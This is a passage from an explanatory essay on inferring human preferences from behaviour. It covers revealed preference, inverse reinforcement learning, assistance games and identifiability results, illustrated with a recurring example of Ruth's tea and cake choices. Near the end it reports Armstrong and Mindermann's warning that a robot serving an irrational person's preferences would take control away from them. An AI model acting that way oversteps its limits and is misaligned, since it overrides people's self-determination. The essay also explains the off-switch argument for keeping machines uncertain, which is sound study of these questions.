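# Inferring Human Preferences and Values from Behaviour, Text and History

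## The proposal that behaviour reveals preferences

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and psychologists infer them from choices in the laboratory. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that AI systems should learn what people want by observing them, because people cannot write down their wants completely enough for a powerful system to follow them safely.

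Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that this fails outside the laboratory, where nobody can specify objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, and a more capable robot would exploit this mistake in the objective more thoroughly.

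### Russell's principles and his evidence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell set out the alternative as three principles, intended as guidance for the people who build machines and not as code. The first is that the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine is initially "uncertain about what those preferences are". The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

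In an earlier essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell counts most of what people have "written, filmed, or observed directly" as data about human actions. Crucially, he says, the same material also holds data about human attitudes to those actions. He compares this to customary international law, which rests on what states habitually do from a sense of obligation. A record of what states do would not be enough, since they do plenty that they regard as wrong. Similarly, a reader learns more about human preferences from a history of a massacre and the condemnation that followed than from the fact of the massacre alone.

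In the essay, Russell describes humans as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, with values that vary by region. He is still optimistic, partly because machines can share what they learn about the values people have in common, and partly because he sees no reason why learning what people want should be intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. This last claim is the most open to doubt. The next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, but a machine that is wrong about what somebody wants may still predict that person's behaviour perfectly well.

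The third principle is hard to deny if "behaviour" includes speech and writing, because very little other evidence exists. But it is weaker than it looks, because behaviour could be the only source of information about preferences and still not contain enough to infer them.

### Preferences, rewards, policies and planners

The discussion needs a few terms, and one person's breakfast can illustrate most of them. Ruth makes herself a hot drink every morning.

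A *preference* is one person's ranking of possible outcomes from less to more wanted, such as Ruth's ranking of tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to a person and compare one thing with another. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, which summarises part of Russell's book, notes that he uses the word as an economist would. Preferences can concern things that nobody buys or chooses. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a character called Marty may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. His purchases wouldn't show this preference, but he might report it if asked. Economists call a preference that a person reports when asked a *stated preference*. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to a person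 based on that person's choices.

A *value* is something a person regards as worth pursuing or respecting. Ruth values her health, which gives her a reason to prefer tea to a third coffee. Values can also conflict with preferences. Ruth thinks tea growers deserve a fair price, but she still prefers the cheap brand when she shops.

A *reward function*, or utility function, is a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents a person's preferences. A score of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee would represent Ruth's preference for tea. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. For example, Ruth makes tea at home, buys coffee at the station because the tea there is bad, and drinks whatever a host pours. The *planner* is the decision process that turns the reward function into the policy, with all its errors and biases. Ruth's planner includes a habit of grabbing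 whichever tin is in front, so on some mornings she drinks coffee although she prefers tea. An observer can see parts of her policy, but not her reward function or her planner.

### From Samuelson to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of inferring preferences from choices in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) restates the basic rule that a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when another is also affordable reveals a preference for the bundle taken. Suppose Ruth spends £20 on groceries in January. Prices change in February, the January basket still costs no more than £20, and she spends her £20 on a different basket. Since she could have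 bought the January basket again, Samuelson's reasoning implies that the new prices have not made her worse off, and we can infer this without asking her.

Economists of the time wanted this because older theory had explained choice by quantities of pleasure, which nobody could measure. Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed to define preference by choice and so dispense with mental states altogether, but economists largely did not follow him. Historians disagree about how committed he was to this proposal. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes that the young Samuelson was a committed behaviourist and finds that from about the middle of 1938 he defended an ordinal form of utility theory, which ranks outcomes without measuring them. Hands (2014), in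 *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference was always a broad programme with sharply different versions rather than a single theory.

Russell's proposal needs to treat choice as evidence of preference, not as its definition. If choice defines preference, then Ruth prefers coffee every morning that she grabs the wrong tin, and she can never choose wrongly by her own standards. Russell's remark that humans are weak-willed makes sense only if people sometimes choose against their preferences.

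Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, also moved the idea from single purchases to long sequences of actions. The paper posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward signal and learns how to behave. Sequences matter because people do many things only for the sake of later ones. A method that scored each action on its own would wrongly infer that someone who fills a kettle and stands beside it likes standing there, when they are only waiting for the water to boil.

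Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. This set usually has many members, a difficulty that mathematicians have since analysed in detail.

### Every behaviour as a choice from a set of options

Inverse reinforcement learning began with demonstrations, but people also reveal their preferences when they choose between things, correct a helper's movements, give orders, write, or do nothing when they could have objected. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat all of these behaviours as choices from a set of options, which is often implicit, and assume that people choose approximately well given what they want.

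The scheme consists of a set of options and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into a course of action for the robot that the machine can score. Switching a robot off shows why the translation is necessary. The person can press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it translates into "the robot does what it has done so far and then stays put", and leaving it alone translates into "the robot carries on". A press therefore reveals that the person would rather the robot stay still than do whatever it was about to do.

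| What the person does | What the person could have done instead | What the machine infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two items | Pick the other | The picked item probably has the higher reward |
| Demonstrates a task | Perform it in any other way | This way probably beats the alternatives |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it differently | The new path probably beats the paths that other pushes would have produced |
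| Gives a spoken or written instruction | Give any other instruction | Actions that fit this instruction probably do better, on average, than actions that fit another |
| Writes a reward function for the robot | Write a different one | The resulting behaviour is probably good in the settings the designer had in mind |
| Does nothing while the robot works | Switch it off | Carrying on is probably better than stopping |

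The preferences a robot should infer from a choice depend on the options the person rejected. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, so the robot should infer that it has somewhere to go. They extend the reasoning to traces people leave behind. If a carpet lies across the short route through a room and shows no footprints, people have been walking round it, and a robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone do so.

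The scheme's weak point is that the machine usually has to guess which options the person had. Inaction is evidence of approval only if the person was watching and could reach the switch. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward, and warn that one with a bad model of the human could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The scheme is even harder to apply to books, because even if a novelist chose each sentence from all the sentences available, it is far from obvious which course of robot action a sentence in *Middlemarch* translates into.

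### One cup of tea as evidence

To turn choices into probabilities, the machine needs a rule for how reliably people choose what they prefer. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For an option c with reward r(c),

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′]

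The parameter β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. Psychologists and economists used rules of this form long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann distribution as the one that adds no further assumptions when all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available.

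In Ruth's case, suppose the machine considers two hypotheses, that she prefers tea by 1 unit of reward and that she prefers coffee by 1 unit. It starts with 50% on each and assumes β = 1. If she prefers tea, the formula gives a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%, that she takes tea. If she prefers coffee, that probability is 1/(e + 1), or about 27%. When she takes tea, the machine applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each starting probability by the probability of her choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that she prefers tea rises from 50% to about 73%.

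Each further cup of tea multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Two cups bring the machine's probability to 88%, and three to 95%. A morning of coffee divides the odds by e, so after tea, tea, coffee the probability is 73%, its value after the first cup.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. A single cup would have been enough to reach 95% if β were 3, while even a thousand cups would provide no information if β were 0. The available options matter too. If the coffee tin was empty on the first morning, tea was certain under both hypotheses, so the probability should stay at 50%. A machine without that information would have raised it to 73% on no evidence.

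### From people in general to one person

Russell suggests that a household robot should arrive already knowing a good deal about people. In his account, machines first use books and other records to build a general *prior*, a starting probability distribution over what humans might want. Novels are useful for this because they show characters making choices and sometimes explain why. A machine then refines the prior as it deals with an individual. For example, it might learn that a man is a vegan and that he voted for Donald Trump. These facts seldom go together in its general picture, so it has to reconcile them, and it ends up with a more specific model of him.

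Suppose the machine in the tea example has read many English novels, and so starts with a prior probability of 90% that Ruth's neighbour prefers tea. If he is a typical English tea drinker, the machine is nearly right from the first morning. If he prefers coffee, the probability it assigns to tea falls to 77% after he chooses coffee once, 55% after the second time and 31% after the third. People who differ from those in the books therefore have to correct the machine repeatedly.

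Russell asks in the Edge essay for very broad priors, which would soften this. A broad prior gives unusual wants some probability, which is essential because a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the person does. He also wants the machine to avoid risk, and to talk with people at length and explore their literature and history before it takes any serious action.

### The assistance game

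A machine that has inferred someone's preferences from behaviour still needs a way to decide what to do with them. A robot that watched Ruth and copied her reward function would try to get a cup of tea for itself instead of making one for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define a game for two players, a human and a robot, in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an *assistance game*. The robot starts with a prior over the human's reward function and updates it as the two interact. The human gains when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach it, and teaching can involve actions other than the ones the human likes best.

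In an example from their paper, a human wants paperclips and staples and can make two items in all. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, so if she were acting only for herself, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of her tastes and took this choice at face value would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but signals that she is nearly indifferent. A robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice therefore differs from the one she would make unobserved, and a method that assumes she is unobserved will misinterpret her choice.

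The machine must stay uncertain about human preferences because that uncertainty gives it a reason to let a human switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to Ruth and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is +2. If it waits and lets her switch it off, and she does so exactly when the action is bad, the expected value is +6. A robot that is certain of the +10 gains nothing by waiting, and if it is wrong, it learns nothing when she reaches for the switch. Russell adds that uncertainty makes no difference if no further evidence can reduce it, since the machine can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. The safety therefore depends on information the human has yet to provide, and on Ruth's ability to recognise a bad action.

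Theorists are still working out how two such players could learn to cooperate in practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated play. Even if the human's preferences change from round to round, the pair earns, in the long run, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The setting is generous, however, because the assistant sees the reward after every round, which no household robot does, and the human has to follow an algorithm too. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, and the paper proves basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences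 respond to the interaction itself.

### Recovery, ownership and value

Russell's proposal combines several questions that can have different answers. One is whether an observer can recover the preference from the behaviour. This depends partly on *identifiability*, whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. It also depends on *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of how people choose and how they actually choose, as with the empty coffee tin. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game so that the human's hidden type includes both her tastes and her degree of rationality, and the robot must interpret her choices without knowing either. To separate tastes from rationality, an observer may need a *normative assumption* about what counts as a person's error or aim,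 which behaviour alone cannot supply.

Whose preference the observer has recovered is a separate question. Ruth may be buying coffee for her husband. A library records the wants of people who wrote and of those they chose to write about. A machine whose actions affect many people would also need *aggregation*, a way to combine their preferences into one ranking or decision, even with perfect knowledge of each individual. Russell lists this among the open problems.

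A robot can also correctly infer a preference that is Ruth's own but is not what she values. She might smoke a cigarette with her tea every morning even though she has been trying to give up for ten years. A robot that brought her the cigarettes would have three thousand mornings of consistent evidence that she prefers to smoke.

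## Mathematical results for rational choosers

Even if Ruth always chose what was best by her own standards, and an observer could watch her for as long as they liked, the observer could not always tell what she wanted. Economists and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what an observer could learn from such data, first for purchases and later for sequences of actions.

### When purchases contradict each other

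Under Samuelson's rule that shoppers prefer what they buy to anything else they could have afforded, two purchases can contradict each other. Suppose that on Monday tea costs £1 a packet and biscuits cost £2, and Ruth buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of biscuits for £10. A basket of 4 packets of tea and 2 of biscuits would have cost £8. On Friday tea costs £2 and biscuits cost £1, and she buys that second basket for £10, although Monday's basket would have cost £8.

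On Monday she could have bought the second basket and £2 worth of extra groceries, so if she likes having more, she must strictly prefer the first basket. Friday's purchase implies the opposite, so no stable ranking fits both purchases.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this check to chains of purchases. Suppose Ruth bought basket A when she could have afforded B, and bought B when she could have afforded C, so she likes A at least as much as C. GARP requires that she never buy C when A is cheaper.

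A rational shopper has to satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat's theorem, from 1967, adds the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. Finding one comes down to finding two numbers for each shopping trip i, a utility uᵢ for the basket she bought and a positive value λᵢ for an extra pound on that trip, such that for every pair of trips

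uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ · (what basket j would have cost on trip i − what basket i cost on trip i)

In Ruth's case the bracket is −2 both times, because each basket was £2 cheaper on the day she didn't buy it. The inequalities then require each basket to have a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

If Ruth instead buys more of whichever item is cheap that day, she spends £8 each day, and the other day's basket would have cost £10. Her choices no longer contradict each other, but they also don't show which basket she prefers, because she never turned down one she could have bought for £8. The bracket is now +2 both times. With λ set to 1 on both days, the inequalities hold as long as the two utilities differ by no more than 2. So one utility function that fits the data puts Monday's basket ahead by 1, and another puts Friday's ahead by 1. More trips at other prices could show which she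 prefers.

Afriat's theorem provides a test of consistency, and experimenters use it this way in the laboratory. A shopper can pass the test just because the prices she faced gave her no opportunity to fail. The test also depends on the assumption that she always wants more of something. Without that assumption, any set of purchases could be explained by saying that she is indifferent to everything.

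### Many reward functions for one policy

Ruth's baskets are separate choices, but much of what people do consists of steps that make later steps possible. Researchers describe this kind of behaviour with a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions A
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
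- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait

A rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now.

In the ideal version of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the agent's whole policy and knows everything on this list except r. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why r still has many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good, including the ones Ruth takes. Rescaling the rewards also leaves the agent's behaviour the same in every possible environment. For example, if the rewards of four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent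 rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. The agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any route, apart from a constant that depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same.

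Imagine that Ruth comes to a street corner every morning. If she turns left she reaches a café, where she drinks tea, and if she turns right she reaches an empty street. She always turns left. Here are two reward functions, with γ = 0.9:

| Step | Ruth wants tea | Ruth likes turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at the corner | 0 | 9 |
| Turning right at the corner | 0 | 0 |
| Drinking tea in the café | 10 | 0 |
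| Walking down the empty street | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is the left-hand column after shaping with a potential of 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else. Under both, turning left is worth 9 in total and turning right is worth 0. Both reward functions give every morning's behaviour the same probability, so by Bayes' rule even ten thousand mornings of observation leave the machine's odds between them unchanged. If it assigns a higher probability to the tea explanation, that is entirely because of its prior.

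Then the café moves to the street on the right. A machine that has inferred that Ruth wants tea now expects her to turn right. One that has inferred that she likes turning left would send her left, where there is no longer a café, and assign that outcome a high reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), makes the general point that reward functions equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another.

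The 9 units cause trouble when the machine attaches them to the action of turning left, because the score for that action then reflects where turning left used to lead. If the machine had instead recorded them as a reward for getting from the corner *to the café*, the bonus would have moved with the café and done no harm.

### Watching the same person elsewhere

An observer who watches Ruth both before and after the move sees her turn right on the later mornings, which rules out a love of turning left. Amin and Singh build a theory on this idea, separating the ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units, from the ambiguity that remains only because the observer has seen too few environments. Observers can sometimes change the environment themselves, as when a psychologist rearranges a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can set any transition probabilities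 on a fixed set of states and actions, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the reward function up to units. They require the right answer only when the agent does care about something, because an all-zero reward fits any behaviour.

Real observers cannot rearrange the world so freely. When the observer has to choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that the simple rule of always trying the environment expected to give the most new information comes close to the best possible selection. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out preferences for actions themselves, such as turning left.

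In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues (2021) find that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward of an agent whose choices are somewhat random, up to an added constant. The scale is no longer arbitrary, because the randomness supplies a unit of measurement. If Ruth chooses tea over coffee on 73% of mornings, the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1 implies that tea is worth 1 unit more to her than coffee. A perfect chooser can reveal less about the strength of her preferences, because if Ruth chose tea every morning, that choice alone would fit a difference of any size.

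The two environments must differ in a way that reveals more about Ruth's preferences. If the café moved a few doors along the same street, the observer would learn nothing about her fondness for left turns. Her reward function must also stay the same in both environments, which is a strong assumption if the second is a new job or a new country.

These results are also relevant to the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the human can teach the robot. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the reward remains unidentifiable in this game because the human and robot act in only one environment, and suggests combining the game with a variety of tasks.

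### One formula from two fields

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. John Rust helped to found this field, and in 1987 he extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust's survey covers both literatures.

Rust's agents make no mistakes and look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. On each occasion, every action gets a private bonus or penalty, such as a sudden craving, and the agent takes the action that is best once this is included. If these private shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, then the probability of each action, from the observer's viewpoint, follows the noisy-rationality formula with two changes. The action's long-run value, leaving out the current shock, replaces its immediate reward, and 1/σ replaces β,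 where σ measures the size of the shocks. Computer scientists call this the *softmax* formula.

Machine-learning researchers reached the formula by a different route. They looked for the policy that matches the observed behaviour but is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid assuming more than they needed to fit the data. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting choice probabilities are the same. Other researchers used a similar formula but treated the randomness as errors.

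This agreement shows that the same choices can have very different explanations, but it is not evidence that people really choose this way. Rawat and Rust call the economists' assumption about the shocks restrictive, and explain that it makes the calculations far easier. Suppose Ruth drinks coffee on 27% of mornings. The formula gives that figure whether she wanted coffee on those mornings, as in the economic version, or drank it by mistake. A good assistant would have brought her coffee in the first case and tea in the second.

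### Impatience, beliefs and fixed points

So far the observer has known how patient Ruth is and what she believes about the consequences of her actions, but real observers know neither. Rawat and Rust consider an observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly. Without further assumptions, even this observer cannot infer the reward function, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about transitions all at once.

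A policy contains fewer free numbers than the quantities that produce it, which makes it plausible that the policy alone cannot identify them. With three states and two actions in each, a policy has three free numbers, the probability of choosing one of the actions in each state. It depends on six rewards, one discount factor and twelve free transition probabilities. Under the softmax formula, the policy shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is. The difference in their long-run values is σ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

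Suppose that Ruth never goes to the dentist. She may dread the drill (reward), care little about what happens to her in ten years (discount factor), or believe that her teeth are fine (belief). Any one of these could explain her behaviour, though they call for different kinds of help. An X-ray would help if she is wrong about her teeth, but not if she is afraid of the drill.

Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They often assume a value for the discount factor as well, although Rawat and Rust cite work that recovers it from choices under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Occasionally the reward is obvious, so an observer can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who want to win the game. Given some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs,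 researchers could use the direction of their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances.

Even with beliefs and the discount factor settled, the observer needs another assumption to infer rewards. A common method is to fix the reward of one action in each state, called an *anchor*, and infer the other rewards relative to it. Often the anchor is doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe this assumption as "far from innocuous", and Ruth's café illustrates why. Drinking tea is the only action available in the café, so it has to be the anchor there. An economist who sets its reward to 10 will infer that Ruth is indifferent between left and right turns in themselves, while one who sets it to 0 will infer that she loves turning left, even though both models fit her behaviour perfectly.

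Some anchoring assumptions are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction online, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story. This let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from hope for the next one.

### When ambiguity does no harm

A machine may not need to know the true reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a test that compares the ambiguity in the data with the ambiguity that a given use can tolerate. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what the machine wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The data are good enough if, for any two reward functions,

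f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The data can determine g only if any two reward functions that would have produced the same data give the same answer for g. Ruth's morning meets this condition when g is "the best turn with the café on the left", but not when g is "the best turn after the café moves". When the condition fails, no analysis of the same data can determine g, because the true reward function could be either of two that give different answers.

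*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that for softmax choosers, with the transition probabilities and discount factor fixed, every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies. One such function has no psychological content and scores each action by the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. If Ruth chooses tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest, tea gets −0.31 and coffee gets −1.31. These scores only restate how often she chooses each drink, yet a machine could use them to compare any two plans correctly as long as her surroundings stay the same.

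The answer can change when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. In an extreme case described by Skalse and colleagues, observed behaviour places no restriction on the reward for a transition that was impossible in the observed environment. A robot that can do things for Ruth that nobody could do before makes some of these transitions possible, so her past actions may contain little evidence about the actions that only the robot can take.

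Comparisons between two recorded stretches of behaviour, which many AI developers ask people to make, might fill the gap. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show that even perfect comparisons can establish different things, depending on what people are comparing. In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. People who compare the rewards within each clip will prefer the first, because only the second car has touched a wall, while people who compare the quality of the driving will prefer the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of the quality of behaviour identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, but that comparisons of the rewards within clips can fail to. An observer who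 doesn't know which kind of comparison people are making can't rely on this guarantee.

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes or no answer, whereas Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They criticize most existing methods for picking one arbitrary reward function from those that fit and then acting as though it were true. They instead consider every reward function that fits and choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest.

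After the café moves, a machine choosing a street for Ruth could lose 9 units whichever way it goes if it considers only the two reward functions in the table. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 4.5. Lazzati and Metelli accept that in some problems even the most cautious choice has an unacceptable worst case, and the remedy is to collect more evidence if any is available. Here, asking Ruth would be enough. A machine with a sensible prior could also just turn right, since few people walk to a café every morning just to reach its corner, but it would then be relying on information about people in general.

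### Predicting choices in new circumstances

This matters to economists because they often want to know what people would do under policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Some predictions of this kind depend on assumptions such as the choice of anchor. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that others hold for every reward function that fits, so researchers need to check each prediction.

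The difficulty would remain even if the observer knew exactly what an agent wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems whose aim the observer can see and whose beliefs about their training environment are accurate. Only the system's *world model*, its picture of what causes what, is hidden.

They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll call X and Y here for convenience.

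Patients have one of two levels of blood pressure, and 40% of them are at the higher level. In that group, X helps everybody and Y helps half. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that holds blood pressure at the higher level. The AI's past results show how the 40% respond at that level, but not how the other 60% would. In one world model that fits all the data, X would help 80% of patients and Y 20%, while in another that also fits, X would help 40% and Y 80%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

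Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, applying it amounts to assuming the worst about the unseen patients. If X failed for all of the 60% and Y worked for all of them, Y would help more patients overall, so the observer cannot rule it out. If 90% of patients had been at the higher level to begin with, X would help at least 90% and Y at most 55%, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose Y. Prediction therefore works best when new circumstances resemble what was already common.

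Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible predictions, and data about the new patients can also narrow it. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. An observer trying to predict Ruth would face the same uncertainty about her beliefs, and would also be unable to observe her aims directly.

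## Mathematical results for choosers who make mistakes

An observer who assumes that Ruth chooses well, or errs only at random, has already decided how her wants lead to actions. But people procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and the observer doesn't know in advance which mistakes Ruth might make. The observer therefore has to use the same evidence to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

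### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the observer every advantage. It knows how the world works and it knows Ruth's whole policy, so it can already predict what she would do in any situation. Its only task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, a pair fits her behaviour when

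p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can be defined to produce Ruth's policy whatever reward function it receives. That planner fits her behaviour equally well whether she wants tea, coffee or neither. So without assumptions about the planner, her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

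This ambiguity is worse than the one a rational chooser leaves. When the café moved, an observer could learn from Ruth's next turn whether she wanted tea or just liked turning left. In the proof, the observer already knows what she would do wherever the café is, and the planner fits all of that behaviour. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are part of her policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on the possible harm, which they take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. *Regret* is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If the reward function could be anything, then whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

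max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · [max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)]

Here π is the machine's policy, not Ruth's. Suppose the machine has to order one of two dishes for her, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the wrong choice could lose her as much as 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method reduces it further. A machine that knows everything about Ruth's behaviour but assumes nothing about her planner therefore can't guarantee her a better result than a machine that knows nothing about her.

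### A slice of cake

Suppose Ruth goes on a diet, and at nine every evening she eats a slice of cake. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining | How she chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most | Buy better cake |
| She hates cake and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least | Take the cake away, and reverse her other choices too |
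| She eats by reflex | 0 | 0 | Eats at nine whatever it is worth | Nothing, since neither outcome matters to her |
| She wants to abstain but lacks self-control | 0 | 1 | Gives in to food she can see | Help her keep cake out of the house |

All four predict the slice of cake. Most people who knew Ruth would pick the lack of self-control, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to extend the other three to anything that anyone does. They call these pairs degenerate:

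- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did.** The reward function gives 1 to the action her policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so Ruth never makes a mistake.
- **The same pair with both signs reversed.** Every action she takes now has a reward of −1, and the planner picks the lowest reward available. Ruth makes the worst possible choice every time.
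- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner produces her policy regardless of the reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. Ruth wants nothing.

The greedy and perverse explanations can also fit further observations of Ruth. Suppose she walks past the cakes when she goes shopping in the morning, though a cake lover would have stocked up. The greedy explanation can accommodate this seemingly good evidence that she wants to abstain if we add a reward for leaving cake in shops to the reward for eating it at nine. If she says after eating the cake that she wishes she hadn't, the remark is, under the perverse explanation, one more thing she did because she least wanted to.

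Even the sensible explanation is risky, because a machine that has concluded that Ruth lacks self-control has a reason to stop her from deciding. Armstrong and Mindermann warn in an appendix that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. They add that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it leaves out what Ruth would lose.

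### Why simple explanations do not help

The perverse explanation seems silly, and scientists usually reject silly explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test the most general formal version of this rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior gives explanations with shorter programs a higher starting probability, typically halving the probability for every extra bit.

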